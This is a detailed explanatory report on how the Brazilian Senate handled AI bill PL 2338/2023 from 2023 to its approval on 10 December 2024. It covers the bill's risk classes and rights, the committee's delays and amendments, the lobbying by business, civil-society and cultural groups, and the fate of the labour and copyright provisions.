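# Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 in the Senate, from the special committee to the vote of 10 December 2024

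## What did the bill propose, and why did it go to a special committee?

Bill 2338 of 2023, known as PL 2338/2023 from *projeto de lei* ("bill"), is Brazil's main proposal for a general law on artificial intelligence. (In this report, PL without a number means the Partido Liberal, an opposition party.) The bill sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It prohibits some uses, permits others on conditions, and gives rights to the people the systems affect. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Federal Senate, filed it on 3 May 2023, and the Senate approved a rewritten version on 10 December 2024. The bill still needed a vote in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, before it could become law.

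### An earlier bill and a commission of jurists

The Chamber of Deputies had already passed an AI bill in 2021, PL 21/2020 by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, and sent it to the Senate. Its ten articles defined AI, set out some aims and principles, gave guidelines for public bodies, and left detailed rules to the agencies already regulating particular sectors. Senators also had three bills pending, two from 2019 by Styvenson Valentim and one from 2021 by Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. Like PL 21/2020, these consisted mostly of principles.

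In March 2022, according to the law firm BMA, the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft a single replacement for the earlier bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, led it with Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília. The main dispute at the time was whether Brazil needed risk rules at all. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) recalled in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that much of the private sector wanted a law of principles only. Their own organisation, the research group Data Privacy Brasil, argued in Senate hearings that such a law would be ineffective without specific rules for dangerous uses. They are not neutral, since the group's co-director, Bruno Bioni, contributed to the jurists' text. According to BMA's summary, the jurists based their final report on the idea that regulation should be stricter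 in contexts where the risks are greater.

The commission's task was to write a substitute for bills already before the Senate. Pacheco instead filed most of its draft as a new bill under his own name. The bill had 45 articles in nine chapters.

### One committee for every AI bill

On 15 August 2023 the Senate approved Pacheco's request for a temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA. Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023), the official file on the request, gives the committee's purpose as examining the bills that came out of the jurists' report and any new bills on regulating AI. The committee had thirteen full members and thirteen alternates, from government and opposition parties. Because it was temporary, it had a deadline, which the full Senate had to extend repeatedly.

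The committee first met the next day. It elected Carlos Viana, of the party Podemos, as chair by acclamation, and Marcos Pontes, of the PL, as vice-chair. Eduardo Gomes, an opposition senator also from the PL, became rapporteur of the bill, whose author was the Senate's president. The rapporteur analyses a bill and its amendments and proposes the text for the vote.

Also on 16 August, Pacheco ordered that the pending AI bills proceed jointly, which meant that one rapporteur would deal with all of them in one report. The first group consisted of PL 2338/2023, PL 21/2020, the three principle-based Senate bills, and PL 3592/2023, which would require consent for AI imitations of dead people. Four more followed in February 2024, covering deceptive advertising, penalties for defamation by deepfake, general principles, and the use of AI by doctors, lawyers and judges. Two of these four left the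 group in June 2024, when their author, Chico Rodrigues, asked for them to proceed separately.

In *Parecer*, his first full report to the committee, Gomes (2024) explained that he built on Pacheco's bill because it was the most comprehensive of the group, with both general principles and specific commands, and already contained most of what was in the principle-based bills. He adopted something from nearly all the others. He rejected Valentim's rule that AI may only assist a human decision, citing protection equipment in electrical networks, which has to act faster than any person can react.

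### Prohibited uses, high-risk uses and the rest

In June 2024, Gomes listed what he had kept from the bill as filed, which was almost its entire framework: rights for affected people, two regulated risk classes, impact assessments, reporting of serious incidents, a public authority and administrative penalties. The contents of each part changed considerably between 2023 and 2024, but the framework was still in place at the final vote. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), a law firm's note from the eve of that vote, describes the bill as modelled on the European Union's AI Act.

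The bill prohibits systems in its top class, excessive risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, explained that these systems damage fundamental rights so badly that no potential benefit can outweigh the harm. Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, proposed prohibiting three kinds: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit the weaknesses of groups such as children or disabled people, and abusive scoring of citizens by public authorities for access to goods and services. By December 2024 the list also included autonomous weapons, systems that enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material, and the profiling of people to predict whether they will commit crimes, a use Pacheco had classed as only high-risk. The later text also prohibits real-time biometric identification in public spaces,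 such as facial recognition by street cameras, with exceptions that include searches for missing people and the execution of arrest warrants.

High-risk systems are lawful but carry extra duties. The filed bill named fourteen high-risk purposes, and Zanatta and Rielli list twelve in the December 2024 text. These include controlling traffic and the supply of water and electricity, school and university admissions, hiring, eligibility for welfare, ranking emergency calls, helping judges find facts or apply the law, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and deciding who may enter the country. Many entries in the later version are qualified. For example, a system for selecting students counts only if it is a determining factor in the selection. Recommendation algorithms, which choose what users of online platforms see, were on the list for part of 2024 but had been removed by the final vote.

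Both versions let the public authority add new high-risk uses to the list. The filed bill required it to hold a public consultation and hearing and analyse the regulatory impact first. Viana, the committee's chair, proposed removing the power to add uses, but Gomes kept it, arguing that new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate.

Most AI in everyday use falls below the two regulated classes. Gomes gave as examples spell checkers, antivirus programs, spam filters and computer opponents in games, and in his view these need no specific regulation.

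### Rights, liability and the regulator

Pacheco's bill gave six rights to anyone affected by any AI system: to know in advance about the interaction, to receive an explanation, to contest a decision, to have a human take part in it, to be free from discrimination, and to privacy. The version the Senate passed applies the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination regardless of risk, but limits the rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human review to high-risk systems.

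The bill as filed had a chapter on the civil liability of suppliers and operators, which covers who pays when an AI system causes damage. In June 2024, Gomes chose to rely instead on the general rules of the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code, which he considered proven by experience. The law firm Dannemann Siemsen's summary of the approved bill, *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024), accordingly mentions "different civil liability regimes" rather than a single rule for all AI. The summary gives the maximum fine as R$50 million or 2% of turnover.

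Pacheco's bill did not name a regulator, only a "competent authority" in the federal administration. Gomes proposed the SIA, a national system for AI regulation and governance. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate it and regulate economic activities that have no regulator of their own. The Central Bank and existing agencies, such as those for telecommunications, health products and aviation, would remain responsible for their sectors. The system would also include a council for cooperation between regulators and a committee of scientists. Zanatta and Rielli report that businesses in many industries had pressed for this arrangement because they did not want power concentrated in a new state agency.

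### A hiring system under the December 2024 text

Suppose a chain of shops buys software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. This example uses the text that the CTIA approved on 5 December 2024, as Zanatta and Rielli describe it. For the articles on rights, it uses the revised text that the Senate attached to the bill's file on 19 December (Senado Federal, 2024). The full Senate made only one change between the two texts, a drafting adjustment to article 44.

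The high-risk list includes recruitment, screening and the evaluation of candidates. Both companies have duties, the software house as "developer" and the chain as "applicator", the bill's word for whoever puts a system to use. Before the launch, either company may carry out a preliminary assessment, a simplified check of which class the system belongs to. Pacheco's bill required this check for every system, but DataGuidance reports that the December text requires it only for generative and general-purpose AI. The software stays on the high-risk list even if the companies skip the check. The authority can reclassify a system after hearing the company, and can order a full impact assessment.

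That larger document, the algorithmic impact assessment, is the main consequence of the label. The companies must prepare it before the system enters the market, each according to its part in the chain. They may choose their own method, but they must at least weigh the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, set out measures against the risks and consider how well those measures work. The shops can request information that only the software house has, within the limits of trade secrecy. The conclusions become public, except for trade secrets.

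Suppose next that the software marks down anyone with a long gap between jobs, and that most of these people are mothers. Under the bill, a rule that looks neutral but puts a group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination if it is abusive or unlawful. A rejected candidate has the right to know that she dealt with an automated system. She can ask, free of charge, for an explanation in plain language, contest the result and request that a person review it. The chain must tell her how to do all this, and its supervisors must be able to understand the system and intervene. If the chain refuses, she can go to the administrative authority or to court, alone or as part of a collective action.

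Her position is weakened by trade secrets, which limit the explanation, and by the lack of a fixed deadline. The text requires the explanation only within a "reasonable" time, whereas Pacheco's bill set fifteen days, renewable once. The chain may also go without human supervision if it can show that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then put effective alternatives in place. How much the candidate could get would depend largely on regulations that the authority has yet to write.

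### How a bill moves through the Senate

A rapporteur's report ends with a recommendation on the bill and on each amendment. In every report, Gomes recommended approving the bill as a substitute text, a complete new version that replaces the original if the senators adopt it. The remaining joined bills then lapse, and only the content included in the substitute survives. A rapporteur who revises a recommendation after presenting a report files a supplementary report, and each of Gomes's supplementary reports contained a new substitute.

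After the rapporteur reads the report aloud, members may ask for time to study it before they vote. Senators Fabiano Contarato and Weverton did so on 18 June 2024, and the chair granted the time collectively, to all members at once. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the agenda for that June meeting, marks the bill as *não terminativo*, which means that the CTIA's vote was not final and the full Senate had to decide.

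Urgency gets a bill from committee to the floor faster. Senators approved it for this bill on 5 December 2024, the day the committee voted. On the floor, any senator can propose amendments, and the rapporteur gives an opinion on them. A party can request a separate vote on a single amendment or passage. The bill needs a simple majority to pass. When there is agreement, the Senate usually holds a symbolic vote without a roll call, so there is no list of who voted in favor, though opponents can have their dissent recorded. A substitute text then goes through a supplementary round, and if nobody offers amendments there, the Senate adopts it without another vote.

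The bill's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), ends with its dispatch to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 for review under article 65 of the Constitution. The text goes to the president of the Republic if the Chamber approves it unchanged, or back to the Senate for a new vote if the Chamber amends it. If the Senate had used PL 21/2020 as the base, the Chamber would have had the final say on the Senate's amendments. Gomes's only stated reason for preferring Pacheco's bill was its breadth, but the choice also left the final say on the Chamber's amendments with the Senate.

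## Why was the committee vote delayed, and how did the text change?

The CTIA's initial 120-day term was due to end in December 2023, but the committee did not approve the bill until 5 December 2024. In between, the Senate extended the term several times, Gomes filed seven reports and senators proposed 198 amendments. Part of the delay came from a dispute in June over whether the committee had held enough hearings, and part from the municipal elections in October. Senado Federal's record of the bill lists no reason for the postponements of 12 June, 9 July and 3 December, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from what senators said and filed around those dates.

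### A first text in April 2024

The committee held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023 and then did not meet for almost six months. On 24 April 2024 Gomes presented a preliminary text, without asking for a vote. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), give 8 May as the deadline for suggestions. Deputies who had worked on the Chamber's own AI bill came to the April meeting, and one of them, Orlando Silva, hoped the two houses would settle on a common text.

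Gomes filed his first formal report on 7 June, and the committee scheduled it for 12 June. Senators had proposed only six amendments to the bill before 11 June, when they filed 21 more. The committee cancelled its meeting the next day.

### The dispute over more hearings

By the time the committee met on 18 June, Viana was impatient. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *16ª* (2024), he said that he and Gomes had been trying to present the report for at least three weeks, and that people kept raising objections they could have raised much earlier. The committee's term, which the Senate had already extended twice, was due to end in August. Viana wanted a vote before the July recess. He also suspected that some of the new amendments were meant to cause delay. People who had spoken at the hearings had already put forward 40 amendments, he said, and he saw no justification for another 40 or 50.

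Pontes, the vice-chair, answered that all the hearings so far had been about Pacheco's original bill. Gomes's text was substantially different, and some of the 2023 participants were now unsure how it would affect them. He asked for five more hearings. Laércio Oliveira, who by his own account had filed nearly 30 amendments, wanted Gomes to read the report only after the hearings. Fabiano Contarato, of President Lula's party, the PT, replied that the committee had already held ten hearings with more than 80 guests, and that it would never make progress if it waited for a text that covered every nuance.

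Pontes had a point about the dates, because the hearings had ended months before Gomes presented any text. Nobody had testified on his new section about general-purpose AI or on the SIA in the form he proposed. But Gomes had taken suggestions on the preliminary text for two weeks in the spring. He did not mind late contributions from newcomers, but he found it strange that people who had had every opportunity to take part were asking for more time.

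As a compromise, Gomes read his report that day, Viana granted all members time to study it, and the committee approved Pontes's five hearings. Gomes warned that, because negotiations were still going on, the text contained errors and some points he himself disagreed with.

The committee held three of the hearings on 1, 2 and 3 July. Gomes read a supplementary report on 4 July, the day after senators had filed another 26 amendments. On 9 July the committee met to vote but postponed the vote. Marcos Rogério, an opposition senator from the PL, had filed two requests that day, one to postpone the discussion and one to postpone the vote. These requests are the most likely reason for the delay, although the committee never decided on them and Viana declared both moot in November. A shortage of hearings is a less likely reason than it was in June, since the committee had just held three.

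### From the elections to the committee vote

A fourth hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, followed on 4 September. The fifth never took place. Viana wanted to delay the vote until after the municipal elections in October. He was running for mayor of Belo Horizonte, as Gomes had mentioned at the Senate's April meeting. The committee did not meet again until 28 November, and the Senate had to extend the committee's term beyond August.

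Gomes read his next supplementary report at the November meeting. According to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 23ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), he and Viana had agreed to let senators propose amendments until Monday 2 December. Senators filed 47 on that last day, and Gomes had a new supplementary report ready by Tuesday. The agenda in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) shows that the secretariat added the report at 12:40 for a meeting listed for 12:47, which would have left members seven minutes to read a complete new text. The secretariat marked the meeting as postponed at 16:02.

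The new date was Thursday 5 December, 48 hours later. In the transcript of that meeting, Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024), Senator Rodrigo Cunha says the text had needed the extra days. Between Tuesday and Thursday, Gomes accepted one more amendment, no. 157, Marcos Rogério's clause against readings of the law that would restrict freedom of expression.

At the 78-minute meeting, Viana called a symbolic vote because there was consensus, and the committee approved the report. Marcos Rogério, who had asked for the delay in July, thanked him for understanding that each senator needed time to think and make concessions. The long schedule produced agreement in the committee, though several senators said they would reopen particular points on the floor.

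### Counting the versions, the amendments and the hearings

One legal tracker calls the last text the seventh version, which is right if the count starts with the report of 7 June and includes both reports that Gomes filed on 28 November. The second replaced the first the same day and listed six more amendments as partly accepted, all on the protection of workers. Counting the preliminary text from April, Gomes produced eight versions.

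The table follows the reports through Senado Federal's record. For 28 November it gives the second one.

| Report | Committee amendments filed by the end of that day | Accepted | Partly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 June | 99 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 July | 129 | 21 | 20 |
| 28 November | 150 | 26 | 29 |
| 3 December | 198 | 26 | 58 |
| 5 December | 198 | 27 | 58 |

Senators filed 53 of the first 99 amendments on 18 June, and Gomes's report of that day covered only the first 55. The total reached 145 on 11 July, after the failed vote, and then barely rose until the end of November. Senators withdrew four of the 198 amendments before the vote.

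In the final report, Gomes listed 27 amendments as accepted and 58 as partly accepted. No. 183, by Izalci Lucas, is in both lists, so they cover 84 different amendments, a large share of the total. An amendment could count as partly accepted even if little of it was adopted. Nelsinho Trad, for example, had proposed rules for interactive AI (no. 149). Gomes called the subject important but left it for future study. He counted the amendment as partly accepted because he had added a general clause under which the SIA would periodically study whether the law needed updating.

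The number of hearings is also in dispute. Chico Rodrigues said on 5 December that Gomes had held more than 80, but only 14 of the CTIA's 24 meetings were hearings. Rodrigues was probably thinking of the "more than 80 guests" that Contarato had mentioned in June. Even that figure may include people who did not attend, since the record lists 69 speakers at the first ten hearings, counting repeat appearances. Gomes had spoken in June of 70 hearings in the committee, which is close to the number of speakers, so he may also have confused speakers with hearings. In the same speech he referred to more than 300 "hearings and seminars", which must include events outside the committee.

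### Which systems the bill covers

The next table compares the substitute text of 7 June, as Gomes filed it, with the one the committee approved in December.

| Subject | 7 June 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Private non-economic use; national defence; research and testing off the market | Gomes revised the scope and exceptions, and clarified the research exemption |
| Preliminary assessment | Duty for all systems, unless regulators waive it | Good practice for most systems; duty for generative and general-purpose AI |
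| Algorithmic impact assessment | Four set stages, seven matters to record | Company's own method, shorter minimum content |
| Extra duties for developers of large models | General-purpose models | General-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk |

The June text exempted people who used AI for purely private and non-economic purposes, though its section on general-purpose and generative AI still applied. Someone asking a chatbot for recipes at home would have had no duties, but the company that built the underlying model would still have had duties even if its users were private individuals.

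The text exempted research, development and testing as long as the system stayed off the market and served only scientific purposes. Other laws still applied, particularly those on consumer protection, personal data and the environment. The text also required the government to write simpler rules for open formats and standards, except where the system was high-risk or fell under the general-purpose section.

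Several senators wanted the law to cover much less. On 18 June Gomes rejected an amendment by Izalci Lucas that would have limited the whole text to high-risk systems. He also rejected one by Efraim Filho that would have defined the regulated systems by a threshold of computing operations per second. Gomes objected that a law tied to a technical specification soon becomes obsolete. Efraim Filho withdrew his amendment the same day.

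By December, Gomes had partly accepted six amendments from Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Oliveira, and used them to revise the scope, the exceptions and the article on the rights of people affected by high-risk systems. He did not tell the committee what each amendment had changed. He refused to widen the research exemption because he considered it broad already, but he accepted another amendment by Efraim Filho, which made clear that the other laws named in the exemption apply to every activity it covers. For instance, a laboratory that tests an unreleased system on patients' records would be exempt from the AI law but would still have to follow the data protection law.

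### From a compulsory check to good practice

The preliminary assessment changed more than any other routine task for companies. Under the June text, developers and applicators had to carry out the assessment before putting any system on the market or into use. Whatever the risk class, they had to keep the results for five years, and public bodies also had to publish theirs. Sector regulators could simplify or waive the assessment.

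A company had to prepare an algorithmic impact assessment whenever its own preliminary assessment classified the system as high-risk. The authority could later correct a wrong classification.

On 5 December Gomes told the committee that he had considerably loosened the rules for both assessments out of respect for economic freedom, and that the preliminary assessment was now good practice rather than a duty. He gave this as his reason for rejecting four further amendments on the subject. The preliminary assessment remained mandatory only for generative and general-purpose AI.

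Developers may now skip the written self-classification of their systems. For a spell checker, this removes paperwork that would have added no new information. The harder cases are systems near the boundary between classes, such as software that sorts job applications but leaves the ranking to a manager. If its developer skips the check, the company avoids the paperwork but still risks misclassifying the system. The regulator can also no longer count on finding a written self-classification for every system when something goes wrong.

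### Shorter impact assessments

In June the algorithmic impact assessment was a demanding document. It had four stages: preparation, identifying the risks, reducing them, and monitoring. The companies had to record at least seven matters:

- known and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights
- the system's benefits
- how likely and how serious the harms were, including the number of people affected
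- the system's purpose and main features
- measures to manage the risks
- training about the risks
- what the public would learn about the risks that remained

If a system could cause irreversible harm, they had to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. They also had to update the assessment throughout the system's life.

The first changes, on 18 June, loosened some of companies' duties and tightened others. Two amendments would have made developers responsible for the assessment, with applicators only as a fallback. Gomes exempted suppliers, which only distribute a system, but kept the duty for applicators because they can feed a system new data or reconfigure it. He also accepted an amendment by Alessandro Vieira that made it the rule for companies to involve affected groups, which the filed text had required only "whenever possible".

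The later changes reduced the burden on companies. To remove what he called excessive requirements, Gomes had partly accepted ten amendments from six senators by December. The approved text lets companies choose their own assessment method, as long as they include the minimum content described earlier for the hiring software. Gomes also required regulators to consider a system's life cycle when they write detailed rules for the assessment.

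Gomes rejected three amendments under which only substantial or structural changes to a system, and not a new purpose alone, would alter a company's role under the law. He replied that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. For example, a shop might buy a text generator to write advertisements and later use the same software to assess job applicants, where its errors could keep people from being hired.

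### General-purpose and generative AI

Gomes added a section on general-purpose and generative AI to Pacheco's bill. The June text defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model trained on large-scale data and able to perform many different tasks, including some its developers did not plan for. It defines generative AI as a system meant to produce or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Most chatbots fit both definitions.

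Before releasing a general-purpose model, its developer had to test for foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, and document any it could not remove. It could train only on data it had collected and processed lawfully. It also had to limit energy use, set up quality management, write instructions that later developers could understand, and keep the technical documentation available for ten years. Free and open-source models were not exempt. Developers that offered their models as an online service had to cooperate with the companies building on those models to reduce risks.

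The section's title mentioned generative AI, but in June its main list of duties mentioned only general-purpose models. Vieira proposed adding generative systems, which Gomes rejected on 18 June but accepted in December. However, the December text applies the duties only where there is systemic risk, broadly the potential for harm across society. Gomes rejected four amendments that sought to limit the section further, on the ground that the text already made this restriction clear. A small company's image generator, which the June list did not mention, is therefore covered only if it poses such a risk, and a general-purpose model without systemic risk is no longer covered. The compulsory preliminary assessment matters more here than elsewhere because it gives the regulator a document from every developer of generative or general-purpose systems, including those that conclude their systems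 pose no systemic risk.

Gomes also limited the duty to cooperate. Each company now has to help "to the extent of its participation", so a developer that only supplies the model is not responsible for everything its customers do with it.

The labelling rule changed less. In April, Vanderlan Cardoso proposed requiring an identifying mark on AI-generated audiovisual material. His amendment was the only one of the first six that Gomes accepted in full. The June text extended the idea to synthetic content in general, with an identifier that lets people check where the content came from or whether someone has altered it. Every later report listed the amendment as accepted.

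## Who lobbied on the bill, and what did they obtain?

Business groups obtained lighter duties for companies and the removal of most of the bill's labour rules. They did not get a closed list of high-risk uses, and the copyright chapter they opposed survived with the backing of artists and news publishers.

### Who spoke at the hearings

The four hearings of July and September 2024 had 32 speakers. Going by the affiliations in the Senate's record of the bill, 15 of them came from companies or business associations. Their share was highest on 1 July, when the subject was how to classify risks. Six of the seven speakers that day were from business: one each from CNI, the software association ABES, Conselho Digital (which represents internet platforms), the AI association Abria and a start-up, and a consultant to Movimento Brasil Competitivo.

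The next day's speakers were more mixed. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Reporters Without Borders, Transparência Brasil and CUT, a trade union confederation, each sent one. CUT's lawyer was the only speaker from a trade union at any of the committee's 14 hearings, even though one hearing in October 2023 had the labour market on its agenda.

On 3 July the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat testified, along with the banking federation Febraban, the presidency's communications secretariat and Google, the only large platform to testify under its own name. CNI testified again on 4 September, as did a technology industry council from Washington. Newspaper publishers had testified in 2023.

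How much a group spoke at the hearings was a poor guide to what it obtained. Business dominated the hearing on risk classes but lost the argument over the list, while the cultural sector had only four speakers in 2024 and kept its chapter in the bill.

### What each camp asked for

CNI and the technology companies wanted the law to focus on the final use of a system, with oversight only of risks named in the law, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), an investigation by the news site Núcleo. In slides from 2025 on the Câmara dos Deputados website, CNI also asked for sector rules to prevail over general ones and for less demanding requirements on impact assessments, even though Gomes had already shortened the assessments.

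ABES (2024) published a detailed list of complaints on 2 December. It acknowledged improvements since July but called the text more restrictive than the EU's AI Act, and objected that senators would vote only three working days after seeing it. It wanted the law to apply only to high-risk systems, excessive-risk systems and general-purpose models. It argued that the bill regulated the technology instead of its uses, and compared this to restricting a chemical compound without considering its possible medical value. This objection applies more to the section on generative AI than to the high-risk list, since most entries on that list already describe a use, such as hiring.

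Large platforms had openly fought PL 2630/2020, an earlier bill on online disinformation. Núcleo found that they lobbied on the AI bill through associations, law firms and established lobbying groups. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, still named Google and Meta, along with CNI, among those resisting the bill.

The federal government officially wanted regulators to be able to add high-risk uses as the technology develops, but the Ministry of Development, Industry, Trade and Services (MDIC) put more weight on legal certainty for investors. MDIC told Núcleo that CNI had brought its suggestions both to the ministry and directly to the Senate, and that the proposals "were not fully accepted".

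Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, researchers with the media-rights group Diracom, argued in Brasil de Fato that the government quietly supported a protective bill until the economic ministries joined the negotiations in late November, and then began pushing to weaken it. They were campaigning for a strong law and named no official, so their account is more informed opinion than proof. The executive was involved in the details of the bill. On 5 December Senator Chico Rodrigues thanked Alexandre Padilha, the minister who handled relations with Congress, and an aide who had constantly suggested "accommodations and changes" to senators.

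In the week before the vote, civil society groups defended a text they had reservations about. Data Privacy Brasil endorsed the 28 November version in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), dated 3 December, despite what it called setbacks for workers. It warned senators against three changes that industry wanted: deleting the copyright chapter, exempting more of the development stage, and dropping the rule on recommendation algorithms. André Fernandes, a member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Brasil de Fato that the bill's controls were only "partially sufficient" because many rules had been turned into good practices. The consumer group Idec (2024) had sent Gomes written comments on his preliminary text in May.

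Employers and workers' organisations both wanted seats in the SIA. An amendment by Laércio Oliveira would have added employers' confederations, and the engineers' union SEESP complained that workers' organisations had no seats. Gomes rejected the amendment because, he said, the system coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors.

The table compares the demands outside the three main disputes with the text that the committee approved.

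| Demand | From | Text of 5 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Law limited to high-risk, excessive-risk and general-purpose AI | ABES | No; basic rights apply to every system |
| Systemic risk defined by a threshold of computing power | ABES | No |
| Priority for sector regulators | CNI | Largely, through the SIA |
| Lighter impact assessments | CNI | Yes, in part |
| No wider exemption for development | Data Privacy Brasil | Mostly |
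| Recommendation algorithms kept on the high-risk list | Data Privacy Brasil | No |
| Facial recognition only with a court's authorisation | Fernandes, of Coalizão Direitos na Rede | Partly; criminal investigations need it, but searches for missing people do not |
| Seats in the SIA | Employers, SEESP | No |

Business interests also conflicted. Viana proposed duty-free zones for AI data centres, but Gomes rejected them because untaxed imports could discourage Brazilian equipment makers.

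### An open list of high-risk uses

If the high-risk list were closed, only Congress could add to it. If chatbots sold as companions for children turned out to do serious harm, for example, they would escape the high-risk duties until both houses had passed an amendment. With an open list, the regulators could add them. But an open list also means that a product may acquire new duties after a company has paid to develop it, and this uncertainty worried CNI and MDIC.

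ABES asked for article 15, which gives the SIA the power to identify new uses, to be deleted. According to Valente and Martins in Brasil de Fato, a closed list was gaining support in the negotiations just before 28 November, but the text that Gomes read that day kept the list open. A further push to loosen article 15, which Zanatta and Rielli describe as "possibly supported by the federal government", also failed.

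Gomes gave his reasons on 5 December, in the meeting recorded in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He repeated that the rules had to keep pace with new uses. He also made an argument aimed at industry, that companies whose risky uses were missing from the list would have an unfair advantage over competitors whose uses were on it, and that this could hurt Brazilian firms.

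The rapporteur did accept that regulators had too much discretion. He adopted part of an amendment by Mecias de Jesus, adding a clause to article 16 that strengthens regulators' duty to give reasons when they add a use to the high-risk list. He also removed risks to information integrity and to the democratic process from the criteria for additions. Industry did not stop regulators from adding uses, but it gained some protection, because a company that objects to an addition can challenge the stated reasons.

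### What happened to the labour rules

The July text's safeguards for workers included measures against mass layoffs, a right to take part in algorithmic impact assessments, and human review of automated decisions that affected them. CUT and Fenadados, the federation of data-processing workers, defended these rules, while CNI and Fiesp, the São Paulo industry federation, opposed them.

On 9 July Izalci Lucas proposed deleting the bill's labour provisions, and two days later Mecias de Jesus proposed adding to them. According to the Senado Federal's copy of the 28 November report, one of his amendments called for a three-party commission to write health and safety standards for platform work. Another would have obliged companies to prevent abuses of workers' rights and guarantee human review.

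Gomes dropped the three safeguards on 28 November. Zanatta and Rielli, who opposed the change, write that he did so in response to requests from CNI. Gomes did not publicly give that reason, but their account fits the rest of the evidence. Valente and Martins also reported that CNI wanted the protections removed, and Gomes later said that CNI had indicated "convergence" with his text. The second report of 28 November listed both Lucas's proposed deletion and de Jesus's proposed additions as partly accepted, but a week later Gomes reclassified all of them as rejected.

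The remaining provisions instruct public authorities, namely the SIA's members and the Ministry of Labour, to develop guidelines that reduce harm to workers, including the risk of job loss, improve health and safety, support collective bargaining and encourage training. The training clause came from an amendment by Fabiano Contarato. None of these provisions gives an individual employee a claim against an employer.

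Marcos Rogério wanted to remove even these guidelines as excessive bureaucracy. Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho, both of the PT, proposed amendments on the same guidelines. Gomes rejected all three amendments, saying that the text offered minimum guarantees and that the debate should mature in the executive.

Costa told the committee that people who work through apps already lose access without knowing why, and that a right to human review was elementary. He filed a floor amendment on it the same day, arguing in his written justification that reviewers could find and correct biased hiring decisions. The unions lost a rule specific to the workplace and have to rely on the general right to human review in the approved text. That right applies to such workers because the high-risk list also covers dismissal, performance evaluation and access to self-employment, but it depends on the context,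 the risk and the state of the technology.

### Why the copyright chapter survived

On 8 April 2024, two weeks before Gomes presented his first text, Pro-Música Brasil (2024) and other organisations from music, film, publishing, drama and journalism wrote to senators asking for provisions to protect creators. The signatories in the Senate's record include the broadcasters' association ABERT, the newspaper association ANJ and ECAD, which collects music royalties. The film workers' union Sindcine wrote separately in May.

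The copyright chapter in the approved text has three main rules. A developer that uses protected works must publish a summary of them on an accessible website, subject to trade secrecy. Rights holders can prohibit the use of their works in developing AI. A company that uses protected works to mine data or train a system must pay the rights holders, but only those living in Brazil. They may negotiate collectively, and the amount must be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account the company's size and the effects on competition.

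Under the bill, a company that trains a commercial song generator on a Brazilian band's recordings has to mention them in its summary and pay the band, perhaps through a collecting society. If the band objects after the training is finished, the company can no longer use the recordings in its database, and it may still owe damages for what it has already done. A university that trains the same model for research has none of these three duties, provided it obtained the recordings lawfully, has no commercial purpose and uses no more than it needs. Museums, public archives and libraries have the same exemption. Rights holders later asked the Chamber of Deputies to delete this exemption, according to slides the Chamber published.

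Technology companies considered these rules unworkable. On 3 December, 22 associations sent senators a joint letter, Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024). The signatories included Brasscom, which represents information technology companies, ABES, the American Chamber of Commerce and nine farming bodies, but not CNI. The associations argued that compulsory payment and disclosure would make commercial AI training in Brazil unviable, so that models would learn less Brazilian Portuguese, data centre investment would go elsewhere and farmers would have poorer tools. They wanted the Senate to deal with copyright separately or, failing that, to allow training unless a rights holder opted out.

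Their comparison with other countries has some merit. As they point out in the letter, Japan and Singapore broadly permit training, and the EU allows it on publicly available works unless the rights holder objects. Brazil's bill requires payment even when nobody has objected. But "unviable" was a prediction, and neither Brasscom nor ABES estimated what the payments would cost. The amounts would depend on negotiations and later regulation.

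Mecias de Jesus noted in an amendment (*Emenda Nº* 161) that Brazil has no consolidated public database of who owns which works, so a developer willing to pay might not know whom to pay. He proposed free training on lawfully obtained works, with a machine-readable opt-out. The Ministry of Culture later responded to the fear that developers would train abroad, saying in slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados that foreign companies must respect Brazilian copyright if they want to offer their products in Brazil. This would be hard to enforce against a model trained overseas.

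Marcos Rogério proposed removing the chapter for a different reason. He told the committee that he agreed with its substance but thought it belonged in the copyright law. When two laws conflict, a court may apply the newer one or the more specialised one, and here those principles could lead to opposite results. He feared that creators would end up with weaker protection, and offered to support an urgent copyright bill that Congress could pass alongside the AI law. Artists would have had to give up a chapter that was about to pass in exchange for a bill that nobody had yet written. ABES also asked for a separate bill, but wanted it to offer far less protection.

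Gomes kept the chapter but still counted Rogério's amendment as partly accepted, along with six others on copyright. He accepted one by Efraim Filho in full. He said only that the changes balanced the interests of the sectors affected. He rejected de Jesus's opt-out.

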